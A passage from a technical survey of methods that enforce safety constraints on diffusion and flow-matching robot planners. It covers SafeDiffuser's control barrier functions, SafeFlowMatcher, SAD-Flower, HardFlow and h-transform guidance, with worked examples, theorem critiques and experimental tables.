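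The same inequality also helps when the start is unsafe. If $b$ is negative, $\alpha(b)$ is negative too, so the inequality forces $b$ to rise. A diffusion planner needs this property because it starts from noise, which usually puts some waypoints inside obstacles.

### Denoising as a controlled system

In *SafeDiffuser* the moving object is the unfinished plan, and time is measured in denoising steps. Let $\tau_k^i$ be waypoint $k$ at noise level $i$. The sampler takes its usual step, random noise included, and proposes a change $p_k$ to each waypoint. Xiao and colleagues replace these proposals with the changes $u_k$ that solve

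$$\min_{u}\;\sum_k \lVert u_k - p_k\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b(\tau_k^i)\cdot u_k + \varepsilon\big(b(\tau_k^i) - \gamma\big) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } k.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly the constraint acts, and $\gamma$ is a small safety margin. A plan with several obstacles has one such constraint for each obstacle at each waypoint.

A waypoint in an unfinished plan is just a set of coordinates, so the program can move it in any direction by any amount. The method therefore doesn't need a model of the robot or bounds on the network. It uses the network only to generate proposals, and the network's size doesn't affect the proof. The sampler can also stay random, because the program applies the correction after it draws the noise.

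Consider a round obstacle of radius 1 at the origin, with $b$ equal to the squared distance from the origin minus 1. A waypoint sits at (1.2, 0), and the sampler proposes to move it by −0.5 along $x$. Take $\alpha(b) = b$, so that $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$. At this waypoint $b = 1.44 - 1 = 0.44$ and the gradient is (2.4, 0), so the constraint reads

$$2.4\,u_x + 0.44 \ge 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad u_x \ge -0.183.$$

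The program shortens the move from −0.5 to about −0.183. This puts the waypoint at $x = 1.017$, just outside the obstacle, whereas the original move would have put it inside, at $x = 0.7$.

The constraint uses a straight-line estimate of how $b$ will change. For this obstacle, the estimate is too low, which is safe: it predicts $b = 0$ after the move, and the true value is 0.034. When the robot has to stay inside a disc, the estimate is too high. With $b = 1 - x^2 - y^2$, a waypoint at (0.8, 0) and a proposed move of +0.5 in $x$, the constraint allows a move of 0.225, which puts the waypoint outside the disc at $x = 1.025$. Later steps would push it back, but an error at the last step stays in the plan. For this disc, a margin of $\gamma = 0.01$ covers the error as long as the last move is no longer than 0.1.

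### What the theorem establishes

Xiao and colleagues call a denoising procedure finite-time diffusion invariant if, from some step onwards, every waypoint satisfies $b \ge 0$ and continues to do so until denoising ends. Their main theorem proves this property under three conditions:

1. The function $b$ is continuously differentiable.
2. The constraint holds for every waypoint at every denoising step, which requires the quadratic program to have a solution each time.
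3. The margin satisfies $\gamma \ge |\gamma - b(\tau_k^N)|\,e^{-\varepsilon N}$ for every waypoint, where $N$ is the number of denoising steps and $\tau^N$ is the initial noise.

The proof tracks the shortfall $V = \gamma - b$ of a waypoint that starts below the margin. The constraint requires $V$ to shrink at a rate of at least $\varepsilon V$, so at the end it is at most $V(\tau_k^N)\,e^{-\varepsilon N}$. By the third condition, this bound is at most $\gamma$, so $b \ge 0$.

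The third condition is easy to meet. Near the centre of an elliptical obstacle, $b$ is about −1, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$ five denoising steps are enough, while the maze experiments used 256. Xiao and colleagues found that correcting only the last step could leave violations, that at least three steps were needed in practice, and that ten gave a comfortable margin.

The second condition fails at the exact centre of a round obstacle, where the gradient is zero and no move satisfies the constraint. A random sampler practically never lands there, but the corrections become very large near the centre. In the example, a waypoint at (0.1, 0) would have to move to (5.05, 0).

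The proof also assumes that denoising is continuous, but the sampler takes discrete steps, so the proof does not cover errors like the one in the disc example.

The 2023 preprint lacked the margin $\gamma$. Without it, the constraint only moves an unsafe waypoint closer to the boundary, not across it. The preprint relied on the sampler's noise to push the waypoint across, so it claimed invariance only "with almost probability 1". The worst values of $b$ in its final maze plans were a few ten-millionths below zero. The published version, which includes the margin, reports a worst value of +0.010.

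The theorem establishes that every waypoint of the finished plan satisfies $b \ge 0$, whatever noise the sampler started from, provided the conditions hold and the steps are small enough to follow the continuous motion. The waypoints may still not form a usable route.

### Waypoints stuck at an obstacle's edge

Suppose the planner is converging on a route that passes to the left of the round obstacle, through (−1.5, 0), but noise has left one waypoint on the right, at (1.2, 0). The sampler's updates would move this waypoint left, toward the obstacle. The quadratic program shortens the first move to 0.183 and the next to 0.017, and the waypoint stops at the obstacle's edge, near (1, 0). Its neighbours in the plan are about 2.5 units away, on the other side. All of these waypoints satisfy $b \ge 0$, as the theorem guarantees, but the line joining them passes through the middle of the obstacle.

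Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap. They define it as occurring when a waypoint lies on the boundary, where $b = 0$, and is farther than a chosen threshold from the previous waypoint. The program removes only the part of a move that points into the obstacle, so a waypoint slightly off the axis could slide around the edge, but denoising may end before it gets around.

The version described so far is the robust variant. Xiao and colleagues recommend it when every obstacle, and every union of overlapping obstacles, is convex, because they say such scenes have no traps, but the round obstacle above is convex and still traps the waypoint. They offer two other variants that let waypoints cross obstacles early in denoising, while the plan is still mostly noise.

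The relaxed variant adds a slack variable $r_k$ to each constraint:

$$\nabla b(\tau_k^i)\cdot u_k + \varepsilon\big(b(\tau_k^i) - \gamma\big) - w(i)\,r_k \ge 0.$$

The program may choose any $r_k$, with a penalty of $r_k^2$. In the maze experiments, the weight $w$ was 100 until the last ten steps, when it dropped to zero. A weight of 100 nearly disables the constraint. In the worked example, the program would change the proposed move only from −0.5 to −0.4998. During the last ten steps the full constraint applies, and the theorem holds with 10 in place of $N$. The preprint instead added 50 denoising steps at the end.

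The time-varying variant requires $b \ge \sigma(i)$, where $\sigma$ starts low enough for the initial noise to satisfy the constraint and rises to zero by the end, so the obstacle in effect grows during denoising. In the maze, the obstacle started as almost a point and grew during the last few steps. The theorem requires $\sigma$ to reach exactly zero, but the published formula for the maze stops at about −0.007, so the finished plan may cut very slightly into the obstacle.

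The relaxed and time-varying variants reduce trapping but don't eliminate it, although Xiao and colleagues list both as free of local traps. In their maze tests, 46% of plans from the relaxed variant had at least one trapped waypoint, and 17% had two or more. For the time-varying variant, the shares were 47% and 21%. Every plan from the robust variant had at least two.

Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) extend the method to several robots in *MA-SafeDiffuser*, with barriers for each robot and each pair of robots. They use time-varying specifications to prevent traps and deadlock, in which robots block one another. They prove invariance under what they call mild assumptions, but in experiments they report only fewer violations than an unconstrained planner, which is a weaker result than no violations.

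### Maze, walking robots and a robot arm

Xiao and colleagues added their method to the trained Diffuser models of Janner and colleagues. In the maze, they placed two obstacles that were not in the training data, an ellipse and a squarer superellipse. The two simulated walking robots, Walker2D and Hopper, had to keep their heads below a roof, and a stricter version of this constraint required more clearance the faster the head was rising. The seven-joint arm had to stack blocks while staying within its joint-angle limits.

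SafeDiffuser reports the lowest value of $b$ over 100 runs, not the share of plans that broke a constraint. A negative value means that at least one plan failed; otherwise, none did. The table shows the robust variant's value for the worse of the two constraints in each task.

| Task | Worst $b$, Diffuser | Worst $b$, robust variant | Task score, Diffuser | Task score, robust variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
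| Maze | −0.983 | 0.010 | 1.598 | 1.519 |
| Walker2D | −9.375 | 0.000 | 0.346 | 0.312 |
| Hopper | −2.180 | 0.000 | 0.455 | 0.430 |
| Arm | −0.065 | 0.069 | 0.650 | 0.925 |

In the maze, $b = -1$ at the centre of an obstacle, so at least one of Diffuser's plans passed almost through the centre of one. Gradient guidance did no better, with a worst $b$ of −0.979, and its task score fell to 0.384.

The score fell by 5% to 10% in the first three tasks, less than the spread between runs. It rose for the arm, perhaps because plans within the joint limits caused fewer collisions in the simulator. The preprint reported a larger drop in the maze, from 1.016 to 0.770. Diffuser's score differs between the two versions of the paper, but its safety figures are identical, which suggests that the scoring method changed.

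Solving the quadratic program with a general solver is slow. In the maze, it raised the time per denoising step from 0.006 to 0.106 seconds, or about 27 seconds for a plan that takes 256 denoising steps. Xiao and colleagues derive an explicit formula for the solution when each waypoint has at most two constraints. If there are more, they keep the two closest to violation. The formula cuts the time to 0.007 seconds per step, or about 1.8 seconds per plan. For the walking robots, each step took 0.040 seconds with the formula, compared with 0.037 to 0.038 for Diffuser alone.

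### Invariance in denoising time and motion in real time

The usual theorem about control barrier functions applies to a physical system with equations of motion given by $f$ and $g$. *SafeDiffuser* applies the theorem to a plan's waypoints as they change during denoising. A proof that the waypoints stay in the safe set throughout denoising does not imply that a robot will stay there as it follows them.

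The corrections can even make a plan harder to follow. Suppose a robot travels at 1 m/s and its waypoints are a tenth of a second apart, so successive waypoints are 10 cm apart. If the program pushes one waypoint half a metre sideways out of an obstacle and leaves its neighbours alone, the robot would have to move at about 5 m/s to reach it and again to reach the next one. The program allows this because each inequality applies to a single waypoint and none limits speed.

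Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only discrete waypoints and leave continuous-time safety to a lower-level controller with its own barrier functions. The preprint also lists a gap between planning and control as a shortcoming. The task scores come from simulated robots acting on the plans, so the plans were often good enough to use. The safety figures, however, cover only the plans and do not show how close the robots came to the obstacles. Ku and Lyu respond to this problem by applying the barrier to a simulated drive.

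### SafeFlowMatcher: generate first, then correct

Yang, Jang and Han (2025) argue in *SafeFlowMatcher* that constraining intermediate samples to avoid obstacles serves no purpose, because no robot executes a half-denoised plan, and that repeated interference can distort the result and trap waypoints. HardFlow applies its constraints at the final step for the same reason.

Yang and colleagues split the work of a flow-matching model into two phases. In the prediction phase, the model turns noise into a rough plan without any constraints, usually in a single large step. In the correction phase, this plan takes the place of the noise, and the sampler runs again with a modified velocity:

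$$\frac{d\tau}{dt} = \alpha(1-t)\,v_\theta(\tau, t) + \Delta u.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant, and the factor $(1-t)$ makes the learned velocity fade out so that the plan settles. The term $\Delta u$ is the barrier correction, found by solving a quadratic program for each waypoint. By this stage most waypoints are near their final positions, so few have to cross an obstacle.

Their barrier condition also has a different shape. With a linear $\alpha(b)$, an unsafe waypoint approaches its target value exponentially and never quite arrives. Yang and colleagues raise the shortfall to a power $\rho$ between 0 and 1, so that $V = \delta - b$ shrinks at a rate of at least $\epsilon V^\rho$, where $\delta$ is their safety margin. The shortfall then reaches zero after a time of at most

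$$\frac{V_0^{\,1-\rho}}{\epsilon(1-\rho)},$$

counted from the moment when an early relaxation of the constraint ends. If $V_0 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this is $2/\epsilon$. Sampling ends at $t = 1$, so if the relaxation ends at $t = 0.5$, the designer needs $\epsilon \ge 4$. With suitable settings, the theorem guarantees that every final waypoint has $b \ge \delta$. Like the theorem in *SafeDiffuser*, it covers neither the path between waypoints nor the robot's dynamics.

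The practical benefit is less trapping. Yang and colleagues reran the maze task with 100 trials per method and a broader definition of a trap that counts any large gap between successive waypoints.

| Method | Plans with a trap | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 100% | 1.435 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 72% | 1.442 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 69% | 1.506 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0% | 1.632 |

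An experiment by Yang and colleagues points clearly to the two-phase design, rather than the switch from diffusion to flow matching, as the cause of this improvement, although no theorem rules out traps. When they put the three kinds of constraint into the same flow model without the prediction phase, 100%, 12% and 41% of plans had traps, respectively. They also measured a worst $b$ of −0.003 for SafeDiffuser's time-varying variant, which is consistent with the small shortfall in its formula.

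In this maze, SafeFlowMatcher scored exactly as well as the same two-phase sampler without safety constraints. However, its score varied with the number of prediction steps. The average was lower with two, four or eight steps than with one, falling to between 1.40 and 1.52, but returned to 1.632 with sixteen. Yang and colleagues describe path quality as largely unchanged across these settings, which fits their smoothness measures better than it fits the scores.

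With the explicit formula, a complete plan took 0.023 seconds using one prediction step and four correction steps, compared with 1.208 seconds for SafeDiffuser. With a general solver, the times were 0.157 and 9.998 seconds. Each step with the explicit formula takes about 4.7 milliseconds in both methods, so the fifty-fold speed-up comes from taking 5 steps instead of SafeDiffuser's 256.

SafeFlowMatcher also had higher task scores than SafeDiffuser on Walker2D (0.331 to 0.283), Hopper (0.917 to 0.435) and block stacking (0.76 to 0.72). Part of the difference on Hopper comes from the flow model, which scored 0.675 with barriers but without the two phases.

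### SAD-Flower: adding the robot's dynamics

In *SAD-Flower*, Huang, Lederer and colleagues (2025) respond to the objection about real motion. Their plans contain both states $s(k)$ and actions $a(k)$. The specification requires every state to be safe, every action to stay within the robot's limits, and each state to follow from the previous state and action under the robot's equation of motion, $s(k) = f(s(k-1), a(k-1))$. They call the third requirement dynamic consistency.

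Barrier functions handle the states and actions. Dynamic consistency is an equation, so it needs a different tool, a control Lyapunov function. This is a quantity that is zero exactly when the goal is met, together with a condition that forces it to shrink. Huang and colleagues use half the sum of the squared errors,

$$V(\tau) = \tfrac12 \sum_k \lVert s(k) - f(s(k-1), a(k-1))\rVert^2, \qquad \dot V \le -\varphi(t)\,V.$$

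A fixed rate $\varphi$ would leave some error when sampling stops at $t = 1$. The rate therefore grows without limit, as $\varphi(t) = c/(1-t)^2$, and the barrier conditions use the same schedule. If the constraints start to act at $t = 0.5$, with $c = 0.5$ as in the main experiments, the error is at most 1.8% of its initial value by $t = 0.9$ and tends to zero as $t$ approaches 1. A single quadratic program at each step finds the smallest change to the learned velocity that meets all the conditions. As in SafeFlowMatcher, the early part of sampling runs without constraints, so that the plan can take shape.

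By their theorem, if this program always has a solution, the finished plan satisfies all three requirements, whatever noise it started from. Huang and colleagues argue that infeasibility arises only for isolated plans that do not occur in practice, and they never encountered it in their experiments. This cannot be true of every task. Suppose a car is 5 m from a wall and driving towards it at 10 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 m/s². It needs 10 m to stop. If it cannot steer around the wall and the plan extends past the moment of impact, no plan can meet all three requirements, so the theorem's assumption fails.

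Dynamic consistency also helps prevent local traps. A trapped waypoint is far from its neighbours, and a robot with limited actions cannot cover that distance in one time step. When Huang and colleagues removed the Lyapunov condition but kept the barriers, the traps reappeared.

SafeDiffuser compared the methods by the largest violation in each plan, averaged over plans, where zero is perfect. The last column gives the task score.

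| Task and method | States | Actions | Dynamics | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, SafeDiffuser | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.20 |
| Large maze, SAD-Flower | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.69 |
| Hopper, SafeDiffuser | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Hopper, SAD-Flower | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Walker2D, SafeDiffuser | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Walker2D, SAD-Flower | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.89 |

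The figures in the dynamics column are values of $V$. SafeDiffuser was not designed to limit actions or enforce dynamics, so its failures in those columns are expected. Its unsafe states on Hopper and Walker2D are more surprising because they conflict with its theorem and published results. In a smaller maze, its average state violation was 0.87 with a standard deviation of 3.77, so a few plans must have failed badly. Either the theorem's conditions did not hold in those runs or the two groups' implementations differ. Yang and colleagues also reran SafeDiffuser and found no unsafe waypoints from its robust and relaxed variants in the large maze.

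SAD-Flower also satisfied its state and action constraints on a simulated hand with 39 state variables and 30 action variables. Enforcing constraints lowered the score where they conflicted with the task. When Huang and colleagues lowered Hopper's roof from 1.6 to 1.4, the score dropped from 0.93 to 0.26, while the flow model without the roof constraint stayed near 1. Enforcing constraints also increased computing time from 0.06 to 0.28 seconds in the large maze and from 0.01 to 0.14 seconds on Hopper.

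Redrawing plans was a weaker baseline here than in the tests of certified guidance. The constraints were new to the model, and safe plans were so rare that redrawing still returned unsafe ones in every task.

The value of the extra guarantee depends on $f$. If $f$ is exact and nothing disturbs the robot, replaying the planned actions reproduces the planned states at each time step, though the motion between time steps remains unchecked. If $f$ is a learned model with an error of at most $\zeta$ per step, the real state can differ from the planned one after $k$ steps by up to

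$$\zeta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}),$$

where $L$ bounds how much the model magnifies a difference between two states in one step. For an error of 1 mm per step over 100 steps, the bound is 10 cm if $L = 1$ but 2.6 m if $L = 1.05$. Huang and colleagues show how to enlarge the safety margin by this amount, and at 2.6 m the margin would rule out most indoor routes. In practice the learned models did much better than the worst case. On Hopper, SAD-Flower still met the state and action limits when its model had seen only 1% of the data, and unsafe states appeared at 0.1%. All the tests were in simulation.

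### Barriers as guidance only

Some planners borrow the barrier condition without the theorem. GADGET, a diffusion planner for robot arms, is one of them. Ghafarian Tamizi, Honari and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Environment and Cross-Embodiment Path Planning Framework via a Conditional Diffusion Model*, define a barrier for every pair of arm link and obstacle, and ask that its value $h$ not fall too fast between denoising steps:

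$$h_{\text{new}} \ge (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{old}}.$$

Ghafarian Tamizi and colleagues penalise violations of this inequality rather than enforcing it. They square any shortfall, average over all pairs, and subtract a multiple of the gradient from the plan. In the earlier example, the proposed move takes $h$ from 0.44 to −0.51. With $\alpha = 0.15$ the condition requires at least 0.374, so the penalty is $0.884^2$, or about 0.78. The gradient pushes the waypoint outwards by an amount that depends on a weight the designer picks, so the waypoint may well stay inside the obstacle. This is ordinary gradient guidance with a score derived from barrier functions, and they prove no safety theorem for it.

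The results also look like those of guidance. Among spherical obstacles, the share of waypoints in collision fell from 13.9% to 8.2%. In two scenes unlike the training data, it fell from 5.2% to 4.6% and from 6.5% to 5.9%. The reported 95.5% success rate among the spheres is the share of tasks for which at least one of 30 sampled plans reaches the goal without a collision, so the planner still needs a separate collision check to pick that plan.

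Ghafarian Tamizi and colleagues also ran the planner on a real arm. They sampled 50 plans, found 38 successful, and executed those 38. The arm hit an obstacle in eight of these runs, and they suspect the cause was errors in the 3D map they had built from camera images. A hard barrier constraint would not have prevented collisions caused by map errors, because $b$ would be computed from the same map.

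## HardFlow: hard constraints on the finished plan only

*HardFlow* imposes constraints only on the finished plan, whereas SafeDiffuser corrects the plan at every denoising step and SafeFlowMatcher does so at every step of its second phase. Zeyang Li, Kaveh Alim and Navid Azizan at MIT posted this method for flow-matching models in 2025 and later published it in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. They treat sampling as a control problem with a requirement at the end, and offer the method as an alternative to projection, the most common way of enforcing constraints on generative models.

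### Projection after every step

The projection of a sample $x$ onto the set $S$ of acceptable plans is the acceptable plan nearest to it:

$$P_S(x) = \arg\min_{y \in S}\, \lVert y - x\rVert^2.$$

Projecting the finished plan once may move it far from anything in the training data. *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (Christopher, Baek and Fioretto, 2024) instead projects after every update of the sampler. Each projection is an optimisation problem, and reusing earlier solutions as starting points keeps the repeated solves practical when $S$ is not convex. The last update also ends with a projection, so the output lies in $S$ whenever the solver succeeds.

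The earlier projections can lower the quality of the plan. Suppose a flow model is halfway through sampling, at $t = 0.5$, and one waypoint is at (0.3, 0), inside a round obstacle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The learned velocity is −3.6 along $x$, which would carry the waypoint to (−1.5, 0) by the end of sampling, well outside the obstacle. Projection instead moves it 0.7 in the opposite direction, to the nearest edge at (1, 0). The network then continues from a sample unlike the noisy plans in its training data.

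Li, Alim and Azizan add that projection handles only the constraints, while a designer usually also wants a short or efficient plan. The theoretical argument for projecting at every step treats sampling as a series of moves towards more probable samples. That argument depends on a particular kind of noisy sampler and does not carry over to flow matching in general.

### Sampling as a control problem

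In HardFlow, the sampler may add a push $u(t)$ to the learned velocity. For a given draw of noise $x(0)$, the ideal pushes solve

$$\min_{u}\; C(x(1)) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\int_0^1 \lVert u(t)\rVert^2\,dt \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dx}{dt} = v_\theta(x,t) + u(t), \quad b(x(1)) \ge 0.$$

Here $t$ is the sampler's time, and $b$ contains all the constraints, which apply to the finished plan $x(1)$ but not to intermediate samples. The cost $C$ expresses preferences such as a short path. The integral penalises pushing, which keeps the plan close to the one the model would have produced from the same noise.

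Solving this problem directly is impractical. The maze plans have 384 moments with six numbers each, so with ten sampling steps the optimiser would have to choose 48,384 numbers. An early push also affects the finished plan only through repeated passes of the network, so even a simple constraint on $x(1)$ becomes a very irregular constraint on the pushes. Standard solvers may not find any pushes that satisfy it.

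### One step at a time

Li, Alim and Azizan borrow a remedy from model predictive control, in which a controller plans ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. At each sampling step they choose one push, on the assumption that no others will follow. To predict where the sample will end up, they use a forecast that needs only one network evaluation. With the straight-line version of flow matching used in their experiments, each step works as follows:

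1. Take the ordinary sampling step, which leads to a sample $\bar x$ at time $t$.
2. Forecast the finished plan by following the current velocity to the end: $\bar\tau = \bar x + (1-t)\,v_\theta(\bar x, t)$.
3. Find the plan $\tau^*$ that solves
$$\min_{\tau}\; C(\tau) + \frac{\lambda t^2}{2\,\Delta t}\,\lVert \tau - \bar\tau\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad b(\tau) \ge 0,$$
where $\Delta t$ is the length of the step.
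4. Move the sample by $t\,(\tau^* - \bar\tau)$.

The forecast for the waypoint at 0.3 is −1.5, which is already outside the obstacle, so with no other cost the sampler leaves the waypoint alone. If the velocity were −2.2, the forecast would be −0.8, inside the obstacle. The nearest acceptable position is −1, so step 3 moves the forecast by −0.2 and step 4 moves the waypoint by half as much, to 0.2. The waypoint is still inside the obstacle, which is acceptable at this stage.

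Step 4 is approximate because finding the sample whose forecast is exactly $\tau^*$ would take repeated network evaluations, and Li, Alim and Azizan stop after one. This approximation lets the solver work with only $C$ and $b$, without differentiating through the network, so a large network takes longer to evaluate but does not complicate the optimisation. They usually skip steps 2 to 4 in the first half of sampling, when the forecasts are least accurate.

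When sampling ends at $t = 1$, the forecast is the sample itself. Step 4 then replaces the sample with $\tau^*$, so the approximations do not loosen the constraint on the finished plan.

### Robot arm and maze experiments

In the first test, a simulated robot arm had to move its tip past six pillars to a target region. Li, Alim and Azizan added obstacles that blocked many routes in the training data. The arm planned 16 time steps ahead, executed eight actions and then planned again. In the second test, a ball had to cross a large maze with two added obstacles, and a feedback controller followed a single plan of 384 time steps. The constraints in both tests included an equation of motion fitted to the training data. The objective penalized the squared distance between the end of the plan and the target in the arm test, and the squared path length in the maze test.

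The baselines included gradient guidance and OC-Flow, which also uses optimal control but treats constraints as penalties. They also included three versions of projection: at every step, only in the second half of sampling, and with constraints that start loose and tighten. Li, Alim and Azizan also combined each version with gradient guidance on the cost. Each method had 50 trials per task. "Safe" in the table is the share of executions without a collision, "steps" is the average number needed to reach the target in safe trials, and the times are for sampling one plan.

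| Method | Arm, safe | Arm, steps | Arm, seconds | Maze, safe | Maze, score | Maze, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.06 | 58.7 | 0.060 | 0.02 | 1.47 | 0.082 |
| Gradient guidance | 0.18 | 61.7 | 0.992 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 6.67 |
| OC-Flow | 0.14 | 63.9 | 0.847 | 0.04 | 1.47 | 3.98 |
| Projection, every step | 0.46 | 67.2 | 0.349 | 0.22 | 1.41 | 10.4 |
| Projection, second half | 0.76 | 67 | 0.236 | 0.30 | 1.51 | 6.2 |
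| Projection, tightening | 0.10 | 63.4 | 0.116 | 0.00 | 1.53 | 4.11 |
| Every step + guidance | 0.40 | 70.6 | 1.556 | 0.24 | 1.56 | 25.7 |
| Second half + guidance | 0.68 | 67.2 | 1.380 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 18.0 |
| Tightening + guidance | 0.04 | 65.0 | 1.074 | 0.00 | 1.53 | 11.2 |
| HardFlow | 1.00 | 52.5 | 0.190 | 1.00 | 1.62 | 4.09 |

HardFlow was the only method without a collision in either task, and it also had the shortest routes and the highest maze score. However, fifty successes in fifty independent trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. Projecting only in the second half worked much better than projecting at every step for the arm, and slightly better in the maze. An advantage for later projection is what one would expect if early projections do harm.

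On the task of controlling a one-dimensional model of fluid flow, HardFlow and projection at every step both satisfied the constraints in all 50 trials, but projection used almost twice as much control energy (0.53 against 0.28). In text-guided editing of face photographs, HardFlow kept every edit within a set limit on visual change, using a fixed number of gradient steps instead of a full solve.

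Li, Alim and Azizan also ran SafeFlowMatcher. It matched HardFlow's safety in the maze, with a score of 1.60 and a time of 7.61 seconds, but none of its trials with the arm were safe. They say it failed there because its barrier corrections could not handle the task's several non-convex obstacles. Yang and colleagues' own maze plans took far less time, so the implementation affects planning time.

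### How hard the constraint is

HardFlow's safety proposition is that the output satisfies the constraints if at least one acceptable plan exists. The proof uses only the last sampling step. It assumes a solution $\tau^*$ to the last optimisation problem, which the sampler then returns unchanged. The guarantee therefore holds for every draw of noise, but only if the solver succeeds at that step.

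Projecting the finished plan once, or projecting after every step, gives the same guarantee. HardFlow's advantage over these methods is the quality of its plans, which the proposition does not address. Li, Alim and Azizan show how much this quality matters by sampling an ordinary plan for the arm and then optimising it once for cost and constraints, without penalising departures from the original. The resulting plans satisfied the constraints, but only 4% of the executions were safe. The optimiser had exploited gaps in the specification and produced physically inconsistent motions that the arm could not follow. Janner and colleagues had built Diffuser to avoid this kind of exploitation.

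The closeness penalty in step 3 limits this exploitation. With $\lambda = 0$, HardFlow's safety rate on the arm task fell to 10%, and with a tenth of the usual weight it was 64%. Weights from half to ten times the usual value kept it at 100%, although the average route grew from 51.6 to 63 steps. Starting the corrections only in the last fifth of sampling also lowered the safety rate, to 84%, because little time remained to steer the plan.

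Even plans that satisfy the constraints can end in collisions. In *DiRecT*, Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) extended the approach to diffusion models, which add fresh noise at each step. In 100 trials per task, 97% of executions were safe in one maze, 94% in a harder one and 100% with the robot arm. They explain that the ball can drift from a safe plan because the learned equation of motion differs from the simulator's. Computing each plan was also slow, taking 18 seconds in the first maze and 98 in the second. Gradient guidance reached 88% safety in their arm test but only 18% in HardFlow's, so how well that baseline performs depends heavily on the setup.

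The proposition also does not guarantee that the solver will find an acceptable plan. Obstacles make the set of acceptable plans non-convex, and a solver that improves a plan locally can stall where no small change helps, even if acceptable plans exist elsewhere. *HardFlow* used a general-purpose local solver, IPOPT, and succeeded in every trial of a harder arm task in which an extra obstacle split the acceptable region in two. *Terminally constrained flow-based generative models from an optimal control perspective* (2026) reports a physics problem in which a solver failed to project finished samples onto the constraint set. Raising the limit from one iteration to 1,000 made almost no difference because the solver was stuck far from any valid solution.

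If no acceptable plan exists, as for a car that cannot brake before a wall, the proposition does not apply, and the algorithm as published has no fallback. A designer can detect both kinds of failure by evaluating $b$ on the returned plan, and can refuse to execute the plan if any constraint fails. This certifies the plan without relying on the solver, but the robot may have no plan to execute. *ConicFlow* (2026) addresses solvers that stop early. It optimises over several sampling steps at a time and includes guarantees for a finite number of iterations.

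Unlike HardFlow, *AegisFlow* (Liu, Zhang and You, 2026) constrains the whole sampling path. Its penalty grows without limit near the boundary of the acceptable set, which is meant to keep samples well inside it. Liu, Zhang and You prove safety for the exact optimal pushes, but their algorithm only approximates these, and they warn that the proof does not cover the approximation. HardFlow avoids this problem by imposing the constraint again at the last step.

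HardFlow's other theorems concern cost. One compares the one-step-at-a-time method with the full control problem, assuming that a solver finds the global optimum of both. The extra cost is at most

$$2\sum_{i}\big(L_C\,\varepsilon_i + \Gamma_i\,\Delta t_i\big),$$

where $i$ runs over the sampling steps after the first. The constant $L_C$ bounds how fast $C$ changes with the plan, $\varepsilon_i$ is the most that an ordinary sampling step can change the forecast, and $\Gamma_i$ allows for ignoring later pushes. Taking more sampling steps keeps this bound finite but does not bring it to zero.

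Another theorem shows that the shortcut in step 4 may make the closeness penalty wrong by a fraction $r(2-r)/(1-r)^2$ of its value, where $r$ measures how strongly the network's estimate of the original noise affects the calculation. The error is at most 23% for $r = 0.1$, but can reach 300% for $r = 0.5$. Since $r$ falls to zero by the end of sampling, this is another reason to start the corrections late. Neither theorem bounds the chance of a collision, and together they do not give a single bound on the total cost of the actual algorithm.

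### Conditioning the sampler exactly

HardFlow changes unacceptable plans into acceptable ones, so its output does not follow the planner's distribution of acceptable plans. For example, the earlier planner with one latent number must pass at least 1 metre from a pillar. Correcting only the finished plan, by the smallest possible amount, would put 49.5% of plans exactly 1 metre from the pillar. Discarding unacceptable plans and sampling again would preserve the planner's distribution of safe offsets.

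Doob's h-transform, a classical result in probability, describes a random sampler that produces the same distribution as redrawing but never discards a plan. *Training-Free Guided Diffusion for Planning* (ICML 2026) applies it to robot planning. The paper bounds the difference between ideal and approximate guidance and derives a probabilistic guarantee that plans satisfy their constraints. It also uses the link with optimal control to design guidance that needs no further training, and tests this guidance on robot navigation, including tasks described in language.

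Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, work out a bound of this kind for guidance that a neural network learns. They write the diffusion sampler in continuous time as

$$dx = a(x,t)\,dt + g(t)\,dB,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to $T$ (the finished plan), $a$ is the learned drift, and $g$ sets the strength of the random noise $dB$. Let $h(x,t)$ be the probability that the sampler will end in the acceptable set $S$ if it is now at $x$. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on success multiplies the probability of a move from $x$ to $x'$ by the ratio of $h$ after the move to $h$ before it. Over very short steps this amounts to an added drift:

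$$dx = \big(a(x,t) + g(t)^2\,\nabla \log h(x,t)\big)\,dt + g(t)\,dB.$$

The probability density of the starting noise must also be multiplied by $h(x,0)$ and rescaled. Guo and colleagues prove that the finished samples then follow the original model's distribution restricted to $S$. They satisfy the constraint with probability one, provided the original model had some chance of satisfying it.

Suppose a plan is a single number that must end at 1 or above, with $a = 0$ and $g = 1$. With one unit of time left, a sample at 0 has a 16% chance of success and gets an upward push of about 1.5, while a sample at 2 has an 84% chance and gets a push of 0.29. With only 0.01 units left, the push is about 101 at 0 and practically zero at 2. As the end approaches, the guidance becomes very strong for samples that are still unacceptable and fades for those that are safe.

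This drift also solves a control problem. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) derives it as the push to a random sampler that best balances expected reward against effort. Giaretta and colleagues start from a version of this problem with a hard constraint at the end of sampling, but its solution is intractable, so they use forecasts like HardFlow's instead.

The h-transform cannot certify HardFlow because, as *h-Flow* (2026) points out, the transform is undefined for a flow model that adds no noise during sampling. In such a model, the current sample determines the finished plan, so $h$ is either 0 or 1 and gives no gradient to follow. The only way to condition such a model is through its starting noise, which is how certified guidance works.

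### Approximate guidance and its error bound

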